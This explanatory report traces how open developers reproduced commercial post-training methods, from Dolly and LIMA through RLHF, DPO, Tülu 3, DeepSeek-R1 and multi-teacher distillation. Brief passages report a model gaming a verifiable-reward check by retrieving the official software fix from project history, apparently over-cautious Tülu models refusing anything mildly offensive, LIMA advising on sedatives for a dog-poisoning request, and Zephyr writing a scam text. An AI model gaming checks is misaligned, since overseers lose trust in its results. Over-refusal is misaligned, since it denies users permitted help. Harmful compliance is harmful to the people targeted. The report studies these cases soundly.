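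In April, Databricks released Dolly 2.0, this time trained on data that companies could use. Willison reported in *Free Dolly* that 5,000 employees had helped write 15,000 requests and responses. The base model was Pythia 12B, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. According to VentureBeat, Databricks claimed that Dolly 2.0 was the first open instruction-following model whose training data was also free for commercial use. Databricks did not claim to have matched ChatGPT, and described Dolly 2.0 as "not a state-of-the-art model".

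OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, published 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Some volunteers wrote requests and others answered them as the assistant. Volunteers also ranked competing answers to the same request, so the dataset included human comparisons for training a reward model as well as examples for SFT. A small number of very active volunteers wrote a large share of the messages, and most messages were in English or Spanish.

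The volunteers also followed OpenAssistant's own guidelines on harmful requests. They were supposed to refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, but otherwise to prefer warnings and useful feedback to blanket refusals. OpenAssistant could therefore choose how cautious its assistant should be, whereas a team that trained on ChatGPT's answers inherited OpenAI's choices.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta tested how few examples would be enough. They trained LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 requests. They rated its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, Google's Bard in 58% and GPT-4 in 43%. LIMA also beat a 65B version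 of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to align a model. In support, they found that training a 7B model on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve it, while more varied requests and better-written answers did.

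LIMA's training set included 13 examples that fully or partly refused a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. For example, it gave advice on sedatives to a user who wanted to slip something "that will look natural" into a neighbour's dog's food.

### The case against imitation

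*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) tested whether training on ChatGPT's answers could reproduce its abilities. Most of the Berkeley team had built an imitation model, Koala, the month before. They trained three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, on amounts of imitation data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (word fragments).

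They prepared a broad dataset and a narrow one. The broad set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The narrow set contained about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the broadly trained models with ChatGPT on 255 requests, again without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern.

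On tests with checkable answers, however, the broadly trained models did no better than the untuned LLaMA, and sometimes worse. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the results were as follows.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

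Training on similar questions closed more than half of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT, while training on the broad range of things people asked ChatGPT widened it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation can transfer a specific skill if the data covers it, but that matching ChatGPT in general would take an enormous and far more varied dataset.

The researchers attributed the crowdworkers' ratings to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the untuned model to 98% for the imitation model. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation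 was mostly right and the imitation model's was entirely wrong, but a crowdworker without the relevant training could easily have missed this.

Larger base models, by contrast, scored steadily better. The study therefore advised open developers to focus on improving their base models. It also found that imitation models wrote less toxic text as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. A developer with an equally good base model could copy a rival's style and caution without paying for its own annotations.

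Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged they had tested only supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. Using the stronger model to supply feedback for reinforcement learning might have worked better. ChatGPT's training data might also have included some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead.

### Twelve datasets on the same models

In June, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), from Ai2 and the University of Washington, reported a broader study done at about the same time as the Berkeley one. Its first author, Yizhong Wang, was also the first author of *Self-Instruct*. The team trained models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on 12 public datasets and on mixtures of them. The best mixture, which combined human-written data with answers from OpenAI's models, produced the first Tülu. Because the team trained the same LLaMA 13B on each dataset, the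 results allow a fairer comparison of the early projects than the projects' own tests. LMSYS never released its data, so the ShareGPT row uses a public reconstruction.

| Training data for LLaMA 13B | Knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics | Wins against text-davinci-003 | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | not tested | 82.6% |
| Dolly 2.0 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 13.7% | 78.9% |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9% | 58.1% |
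| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT (Vicuna) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% | 2.5% |
| Tülu mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 56.5% | 0.1% |
| *ChatGPT, for comparison* | 67.9 | 76.0 | 83.6% | 27.7% |

The ShareGPT model won 84% as often as ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the judge, but its mathematics score was only 36% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4's verdicts had a 0.96 correlation with the number of different words a model used per answer. This is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' findings about style.

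The two studies disagree about whether imitation improves a model's abilities or only its style. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on ShareGPT data nearly doubled the mathematics score and also improved knowledge and programming. Part of the knowledge gain may come from testing the models without sample questions, which puts an untuned model at a disadvantage. Gudibande and colleagues gave five. The lack of samples cannot explain the mathematics gain, because the untuned model saw eight worked examples in that test. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation data can improve models significantly if it covers a wide range of skills.

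"How Far Can Camels Go?", the paper that introduced Tülu, found that open models still trailed ChatGPT. The best of its models on each test reached on average 87% of ChatGPT's score and 73% of GPT-4's. The 87% figure combines results from different models on different tests, so it isn't directly comparable to Vicuna's 92%. Tülu 65B alone averaged 78% of ChatGPT's score, and in programming it scored 49.4 to ChatGPT's 88.4.

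Several of the open models did better than ChatGPT on toxicity. The test prompts models to write hateful text about various groups, and the Tülu 13B model almost never did, whereas ChatGPT did more than a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to refuse anything that looked mildly offensive, without balancing refusal and help as ChatGPT did. The OpenAssistant result shows that a model could learn similar caution from data written by volunteers, without OpenAI's answers, but models trained on Dolly's employee-written data learned very little of it.

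### What later work upheld

The finding that people and model judges mistake style for substance has held up well, and Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval both later had to correct for this bias.

The advice to build better base models also proved sound. After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned its 7B model on the same data they had used for the original Llama 7B. The new model had seen twice as much text in pretraining, and its average score was 45.7, up from 38.3 for the original and about level with the older 13B model. The 2024 comparison of three post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 also supports the advice, since their skill scores were similar.

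Gudibande and colleagues went too far, however, in arguing more generally that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little or no capability. Developers now get a growing share of capability gains from post-training, although much of it uses reinforcement learning, which the study did not test. Open developers also had an alternative to using ChatGPT's answers or writing their own. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (August 2023), Li, Yu and colleagues had a model take good passages from the web and write the request that each might answer. After two rounds, their LLaMA model ranked higher on AlpacaEval than every other LLaMA model trained without distillation.

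Later work supports LIMA's claim only in part. Researchers turned pretrained models into passable assistants using only a well-designed prompt, which supports the idea that the models have already learned much of the behaviour. But *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such results show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. Zhou and colleagues also judged LIMA by human preferences, ChatGPT's grades and their own reading of the answers. These measures reward style most, so their finding that more data didn't help may not apply to skills such as mathematics.

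Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Wang and colleagues raised LLaMA 13B's mathematics score from 14.5 to 40.0 with 100,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. One can describe this as a new capability or as something the model had already learned that the training brought out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for leaving "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, which let supporters and critics argue about different things.

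## When could outsiders train on preferences as the large companies did?

Most of the open chatbots of spring 2023 copied only the first step of the InstructGPT recipe, supervised fine-tuning. Reward models and reinforcement learning took longer to spread. In October, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) found that open-source developers still scarcely used feedback, though companies used it widely in closed models. Two open projects changed that within weeks by using a simpler algorithm and replacing human judges with GPT-4. Another year passed before an outside group could match a large company's post-training of the same pretrained model.

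### Why RLHF was slow to spread

The usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. It uses four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of the SFT model for the penalty term, the reward model, and a value function that estimates how well an unfinished answer will eventually score. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes apiece, the four take up 56 gigabytes, most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 processor. Training needs further memory on top of that. A developer must also get the reward model right first. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a poor one can spoil everything that follows.

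PPO also requires the model to write new answers throughout training, which is slow. The setup Meta used to spread its 70-billion-parameter model over many processors handled parameter updates well but made writing answers about 20 times slower. Its engineers therefore had to reassemble the weights on each machine before every round of writing. An iteration took about 330 seconds and a run had 200 to 400 iterations, so one run lasted about 18 to 37 hours. Runs could also fail if the model drifted too far from the text on which the reward model was accurate.

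Cui and colleagues considered data the main obstacle, ahead of the algorithm. OpenAssistant's volunteers had produced about 18,000 usable pairs of answers, and Anthropic had published about 118,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Other public sets were small or covered a single task such as summarizing.

### Llama 2-Chat

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) was the first detailed account of RLHF over several rounds from a large company that also released the weights. The chat models, Llama 2-Chat, have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

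Meta started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It had annotators write 27,540 examples rather than use millions of third-party ones, many of which lacked variety or quality. The team examined 180 of the new examples and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so Meta moved more of its annotation effort to preference comparisons.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 12 times as many as in Anthropic's public helpfulness set. It trained its reward models on these and a further 1.5 million public comparisons. More than two thirds of the public ones came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but some came from data published by two closed competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic.

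Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, because detailed instructions for making a bomb may be helpful without being safe. Meta trained a reward model on each kind of judgement. Guessing would predict the annotators' choice 50% of the time, and the safety model predicted it in 64.5% of safety comparisons but only 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons. These figures are low mainly because many pairs were close. When annotators marked one answer as significantly better, the safety model predicted their choice in 94.3% of safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model did so in 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons.

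If Meta had tagged a prompt as likely to produce unsafe answers, or if an answer's safety score fell below 0.15, it trained the model on the safety score alone, however helpful the answer was. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

Meta repeated the process through five versions. It collected new comparisons every week and had annotators judge answers from recent versions, because a reward model is less accurate on text unlike its training data. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, a simpler method than PPO. The 70B model wrote several answers to a prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta continued SFT on that answer. Meta then added PPO on top. The smaller models were trained on the 70B model's selected answers, so they were partly distilled from it. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, which Meta fixed by adding the best answers from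 earlier rounds back into the training data.

Human raters compared Llama 2-Chat 70B with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. It won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no programming or reasoning. Programming was a weak point for Llama 2, whose pretrained 70B model scored 29.9 on a standard test, against 48.1 for GPT-3.5.

Meta published its method and the chat models but did not release its preference comparisons or either reward model. Outside groups could now read how a large company did RLHF, but they still needed a million comparisons or a method that didn't require them.

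### Direct preference optimization

Two months earlier, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to train on preferences without using a reward model or value function, or generating answers during training. The team worked at Stanford University, so DPO did not come from a frontier developer.

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise the average of

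r(x, y) − β log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

where, as before, p is the model in training, p₀ the SFT model and β the weight of the penalty. Consider the model

p\*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

which takes the SFT model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

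r(x, y) = β log(p\*(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

With this in place of r, the goal becomes to maximise the average of

β log Z(x) − β log(p(y|x) / p\*(y|x))

The first term does not depend on p. The average of log(p/p\*) over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the best possible model is p\*.

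Nobody can compute Z(x), because it covers every possible answer. But the reward-model loss, −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), uses only the difference between the rewards of the preferred answer y₁ and the other answer y₂. Both answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. With the model in training in the place of p\*, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log(p(y₁|x)/p₀(y₁|x)) − β log(p(y₂|x)/p₀(y₂|x)))

Everything in this formula is a probability that the two language models can calculate for a given text, so a developer can minimise the formula much as they would minimise the loss in supervised fine-tuning.

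Suppose two answers to the moon-landing request are each 100 tokens long and β is 0.1. Before training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Training then makes each token of the preferred answer 5% more probable than under the SFT model, and each token of the rejected answer 5% less probable. The first logarithm is now 100 × log 1.05, or 4.9, and the second is 100 × log 0.95, or −5.1. Their difference is 10, and multiplying it by β gives 1. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the loss is 0.31. A reward model that scored the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one would have the same loss, so the language model now contains an implicit reward model.

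Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is scaled by a weight, which is larger the more wrong the model's implicit ranking is. For this pair the weight is 0.27, down from 0.5 at the start, and it would be 0.73 if the model ranked the answers in the wrong order by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

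The derivation assumes that human choices follow the logistic formula, and a real model never reaches the ideal p\*. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO uses scores for answers the model writes during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as more stable and much less complex than RLHF. But the original experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters, and DPO needed comparisons just as RLHF did.

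### GPT-4 in place of the annotators

In October 2023, Cui and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, supplied the comparisons in a dataset called UltraFeedback. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, they collected answers from four models picked at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not on harm, and gave a reason for each score. The dataset yields about 340,000 comparison pairs.

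The team combined these scores with public human comparisons to train a 13-billion-parameter reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% for Meta's unreleased 70B helpfulness model. A version trained on GPT-4's scores alone agreed 66.7% of the time. GPT-4 had replaced much of the annotation that Meta paid people to do, but the human data still improved the model.

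A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released Zephyr-7B in the same month (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). They started from Mistral 7B, a newly released pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written. For DPO, they used four answers to each prompt, pairing the one GPT-4 had scored highest with one picked at random from the other three. Their training runs took two to four hours on 16 A100s.

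Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge. It beat Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B (6.86) despite having a tenth of the parameters and no human annotation of its own, but trailed GPT-3.5 (7.94), Anthropic's Claude 2 (8.06) and GPT-4 itself (8.99). However, GPT-4 had also labelled Zephyr's training data, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its output. They found Zephyr much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and programming.

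Their trials with parts of the recipe show how much DPO contributed. SFT alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and adding DPO raised this to 7.00. Replacing DPO with more SFT on the best answers in UltraFeedback gave only 6.19, so the model benefited from the contrast between good and bad answers, not just from more good ones. DPO without SFT scored 4.76. On AlpacaEval, however, adding DPO to SFT changed the score by only 0.4 points, well within the error.

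In November 2023, Ivison, Wang and colleagues made Tülu 2 by applying Zephyr's settings to Llama 2 (*Camels in a Changing Climate*). The settings worked without adjustment. DPO on the 70B version, the largest publicly released DPO model they knew of, took about a week on a 512-core Google TPU system.

| Model | School mathematics | Programming | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
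| Zephyr 7B | 28.0 | 54.3 | 7.35 | 86.3% | 64.0% |
| Tülu 2 70B, SFT only | 73.0 | 68.5 | 7.49 | 86.6% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 2 70B with DPO | 71.5 | 68.9 | 7.89 | 95.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 76.5 | 88.0 | 8.39 | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 95.0 | 87.0 | 9.18 | 91.2% | 0.6% |

Tülu 2 beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval but trailed it by more than 20 points in mathematics. DPO had made its answers 40% longer, which probably raised its AlpacaEval score. DPO hardly changed its knowledge or programming scores, and it lowered a multilingual reading score from 53.6 to 35.8, perhaps because the training data were mostly English. UltraFeedback also contained the prompts of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so Ivison and colleagues left the test out of their comparisons. Zephyr's published TruthfulQA score, 57.4 against 44.9 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, is therefore weak evidence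 of its truthfulness.

Zephyr and Tülu 2 differed most on toxicity. Zephyr wrote hateful text in response to 64% of the prompts designed to produce it, while a Tülu 2 model of the same size, trained with DPO on the same dataset, did so for only 0.5%. Tunstall and colleagues had deliberately left safety aside when making Zephyr, and in their own examples it wrote a scam text message and added a disclaimer. The difference in toxicity must come mainly from the earlier stages, where the two projects used different pretrained models and different SFT data. Zephyr's SFT conversations had been filtered for helpfulness, while Tülu 2 learned partly from real exchanges with ChatGPT.

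### Tülu 3

A year later, in November 2024, Lambert and colleagues called Tülu 2 and Zephyr outdated on many metrics. Both did well in chat tests but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. To try to catch up, Ai2 trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 in three stages to make Tülu 3.

The first stage was SFT on 939,344 prompts, nearly three times as many as for Tülu 2. About half concerned mathematics or programming. To fill gaps in the public datasets, Ai2 had GPT-4o write problems from the points of view of many invented people, such as a machine-learning researcher. Without these different points of view, a model asked for many problems soon repeats itself.

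The second stage was DPO on 354,192 comparisons. Ai2 extended the UltraFeedback method by including answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model, so that training addressed that model's own mistakes. Ai2 also used a variant of DPO that divides each logarithm in the loss by the length of the answer, so that answers gain less from length alone. The third stage was RLVR on mathematics problems and precise instructions.

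Tülu 3's SFT mixture included three datasets made for safety, whereas Tülu 2's had none. The three datasets contained 110,983 prompts, or 12% of the mixture. They included openly harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into complying, and requests that a model should decline for other reasons. The same sources supplied about 15% of the prompts for DPO.

Ai2 also searched the training data for test questions. A popular programming dataset overlapped with HumanEval, a standard programming test, and three other datasets overlapped with Ai2's own safety tests. Ai2 released cleaned versions of all four. It also cleaned UltraFeedback, removing the ShareGPT conversations because the people who posted them had never agreed to their use in training. For every skill except safety, Ai2 kept a second set of tests whose scores it did not look at during development.

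The 70B model's scores after each stage, with those of Meta's version and two smaller commercial models, were as follows.

| Model | Average of 12 tests | Competition mathematics | Precise instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 72.6 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 26.3 | 94.4 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 76.2 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 49.6 | 89.0 |
| Tülu 3, after RLVR | 76.2 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 88.3 |
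| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 74.1 | 56.4 | 88.0 | 33.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6 | 67.9 | 83.5 | 49.7 | 84.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3 | 68.0 | 86.3 | 47.3 | 91.8 |

The Tülu 3 results support the claim that Ai2 had matched Meta's post-training on skills and published everything needed to repeat it, which is remarkable for a non-profit. Lambert and colleagues went further and concluded that Tülu 3 surpassed Llama 3.1 Instruct, but its lead comes entirely from two tests, AlpacaEval 2 and safety. On the other ten, Tülu 3 averages 77.7 and Meta's model 78.0. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge answers, and Ai2 could see the safety tests while choosing its data.

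Comparisons with other models are less reliable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 72.8 but scored only 34.2 on a reading test where Tülu 3 scored 74.3. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores to models not following the test's format. If Qwen had matched Tülu 3 on that test, their averages would have been almost the same. At the smallest size, Qwen led 66.5 to 65.1. GPT-4o mini had a similarly low score on the reading test, and some figures for the commercial models are statistical estimates.

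Not every training stage improved every skill. DPO lowered the safety score by between 2 and 6 points at all three model sizes, so the Tülu 3 versions trained only on example answers scored highest on safety. DPO also lowered the 8B model's programming score from 86.2 to 83.9. RLVR did not change the 70B model's average score. DPO had lowered the 405B model's score in competition mathematics, but RLVR then raised it from 59.9 to 67.3. Some of the other public datasets Ai2 tried in well-studied areas such as mathematics brought no further benefit. Ai2 used DPO for preference training throughout development and for the final models, because it was simpler and cheaper to experiment with than PPO.

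### How long preference training took to spread

The lags depend on what counts as the same method.

| Method and first description | Later event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for general requests, March 2022 | Meta releases Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | 16 months (adoption) |
| RLHF for general requests, March 2022 | Cui and colleagues train with PPO and a public reward model, October 2023 | 19 months (reproduction) |
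| DPO, May 2023 | Hugging Face releases Zephyr with data and code, October 2023 | 5 months (both) |
| DPO, May 2023 | Ai2 repeats it with 70 billion parameters, November 2023 | 6 months (both) |

The 19 months are an upper limit, since any earlier public copy would shorten them. Tunstall and colleagues mention another open project, Xwin-LM, that used PPO at about the same time. The figure also relies on a loose definition of reproduction, because GPT-4 made many of the judgements that people had made for OpenAI. Under a stricter definition, which requires results as good as a large company's from the same pretrained model, the lag is 32 months, from InstructGPT to Tülu 3. The DPO lags are short partly because the method spread from a university to other groups with modest resources, and its inventors had designed it to be easy to run.

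Progress came in steps because a new recipe needed several components at once. DPO was available from May 2023, but there was no large, varied set of comparisons until UltraFeedback appeared in October. Mistral 7B had come out just before that, and Zephyr followed by the end of the month. The next advance needed components that were harder to assemble, including data for many separate skills, safety data, and tests reliable enough to choose between data mixtures. Ai2 and others built much of this during 2024. The real conversations that replaced ShareGPT, the three safety datasets, and the technique of writing problems for invented people all date from that year.

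Outsiders had to wait for other developers to release some of the ingredients. Ai2 built Tülu 2 on Llama 2 and Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1, so it could not train either until Meta had released those pretrained models. Closed models supplied much of the rest. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and for Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the new mathematics problems and solutions while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs.

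## How did reasoning training spread, and in which direction?

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning and that scores rose both with more training and with more time to reason. It did not disclose the algorithm, the data or the rewards, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training this kind of model. Since then, open-weight developers have been the first to describe some new post-training methods, and other companies, including American ones, have adopted them.

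### Rewards from a check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, and the reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Ai2 coined the name in Tülu 3 in November 2024, according to Interconnects, and DeepSeek used much the same idea a month later in its V3 model.

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced earlier in 2024. Like PPO, it needs to know whether an answer did better than expected. PPO relies on its value function for this. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

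Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer. Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 40, which is 820, and the model's four answers end in 820, 800, 780 and 840. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. GRPO then makes every token of the first answer more probable and every token of the others less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

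If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer outcome always counts for more. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore try to remove problems that are too easy or too hard. Nvidia discarded every problem that one of its programming models already solved in all eight attempts, which left only about 3,500 (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

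GRPO removes the value function and RLVR removes the reward model, so only two of PPO's four networks remain, the model being trained and a frozen copy of it. Generating the answers takes the most compute. Nvidia's main RLVR run used 16 answers per prompt and 8,192 answers per update, each up to 48,000 tokens long at first and 64,000 later.

A check also rewards a model for cheating if the cheating passes. When Nvidia trained a model to fix software, the model could still find the official fix in the project's stored history. Nvidia's engineers deleted the later versions and blocked commands that might have downloaded them again.

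Many requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no such check, and for these developers still rely on judges. Xiaomi uses a language model to grade answers for helpfulness and safety against detailed written criteria (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for V4 and trained V4 itself to grade answers as well as write them, which it says requires very little human annotation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Four years after InstructGPT, the published recipes no longer centered on human comparisons, which had been hard for outsiders to collect.

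### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and an account of the training. The company first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. The training rewarded only correct answers and following a set format. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model learned to reason at length without seeing examples of such reasoning, but its text was hard to read and sometimes switched language midway.

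R1 itself went through four stages.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on a fairly small set of long, readable solutions, so that reinforcement learning had a better starting point.
2. It ran GRPO on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.
3. The resulting model wrote many answers. DeepSeek kept the good ones, added examples of ordinary tasks such as writing, and used the mixture for another round of supervised fine-tuning.
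4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general requests.

DeepSeek reported 79.8% on the AIME for R1, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1. The contest has 30 questions, so the difference is less than one question. Much of the behaviour of InstructGPT and Tülu 3 came from training on examples and preferences, whereas R1's came mostly from large-scale RLVR, with supervised fine-tuning used to prepare the model beforehand or correct remaining problems afterwards. According to Finbarr Timbers, who worked on post-training at Ai2, most leading recipes dropped DPO at about this time.

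The first public copies appeared within days. On 24 January, a group at Berkeley released TinyZero, which used R1-Zero's approach to teach a model with 3 billion parameters a number puzzle for less than $30. TinyZero showed that other developers could make the algorithm work, but a model that solves one kind of puzzle falls far short of R1. On 28 January, Hugging Face began a larger project, Open-R1, to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released.

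DeepSeek also offered an easier way to get a small reasoning model. It fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the same model trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. A developer with little money could get a better small model by distilling R1 than by repeating its training.

### Olmo 3

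Ai2 released Olmo 3, its first fully open family of reasoning models, in November 2025, with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes three variants. Think reasons at length before answering, while Instruct answers immediately. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in the same order as Tülu 3 but with different data. RL-Zero skips the first two stages, as R1-Zero did. Because Ai2 also published the pretraining data, researchers can check what RL-Zero was trained on before reinforcement learning began.

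The SFT data came largely from strong open-weight models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek. For DPO, Ai2 paired answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and treated the larger model's answer as better. The pairs therefore needed no judge, unlike those in UltraFeedback. Nathan Lambert, who led much of this work before he left Ai2, suspects that DPO still helps developers who train on other models' answers, because such training leaves small flaws that DPO can correct.

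The pretrained Olmo 3 models beat other fully open ones such as Marin 32B and Apertus 70B. They did about as well as open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma in some areas, including question answering, but worse in mathematics and programming. Wolfe suggests that openness may explain part of this gap. Ai2 has to leave out certain sources to keep a licence that allows commercial use, whereas developers who don't disclose their data face no such restriction in practice. After post-training, Ai2 said, the 32B Think model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on reasoning tests, although Qwen3 was trained on about six times as much text.

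Olmo 3 appeared ten months after R1 and 14 months after o1-preview. Timbers considers that respectable for a small institute. Lambert is less satisfied because Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding R1's. That was easier but, in his view, leaves less room for improvement. The ten months therefore show how long Ai2 took to adopt reasoning training in a fully open model, but are little evidence of how long a full copy of R1 would have taken.

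### Many teachers, one student

By late 2025, developers wanted one model to do mathematics, write software, search the web and follow precise instructions. Training these skills together with reinforcement learning tends to improve one at the expense of another. Xiaomi developed multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) to address this problem. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the method.

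1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples from every domain.
2. It makes several copies of this model and trains each with reinforcement learning in one domain. These become the teachers. Separate teams can train them at the same time, each with its own settings.
3. The student starts from the fine-tuned model of step 1 and writes an answer to a prompt, say a mathematics problem.
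4. The mathematics teacher reads the student's answer and calculates how probable it would have found each token. It writes nothing itself.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new prompts.

In the simplest version, the advantage of each token is

log(probability under the teacher / probability under the student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%, the advantage is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes the token more probable. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is log 0.1, or −2.30, and training makes it less probable. Scoring each token this way is much more informative than GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even if one begins a correct step and another begins a mistake.

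"On-policy" means the student model trains on text it wrote itself. Alpaca and Vicuna trained on text from a stronger model, so they were not trained to recover from their own mistakes. Xiaomi also adds the ordinary reward for answers that pass a check, so training can push the student beyond its teacher.

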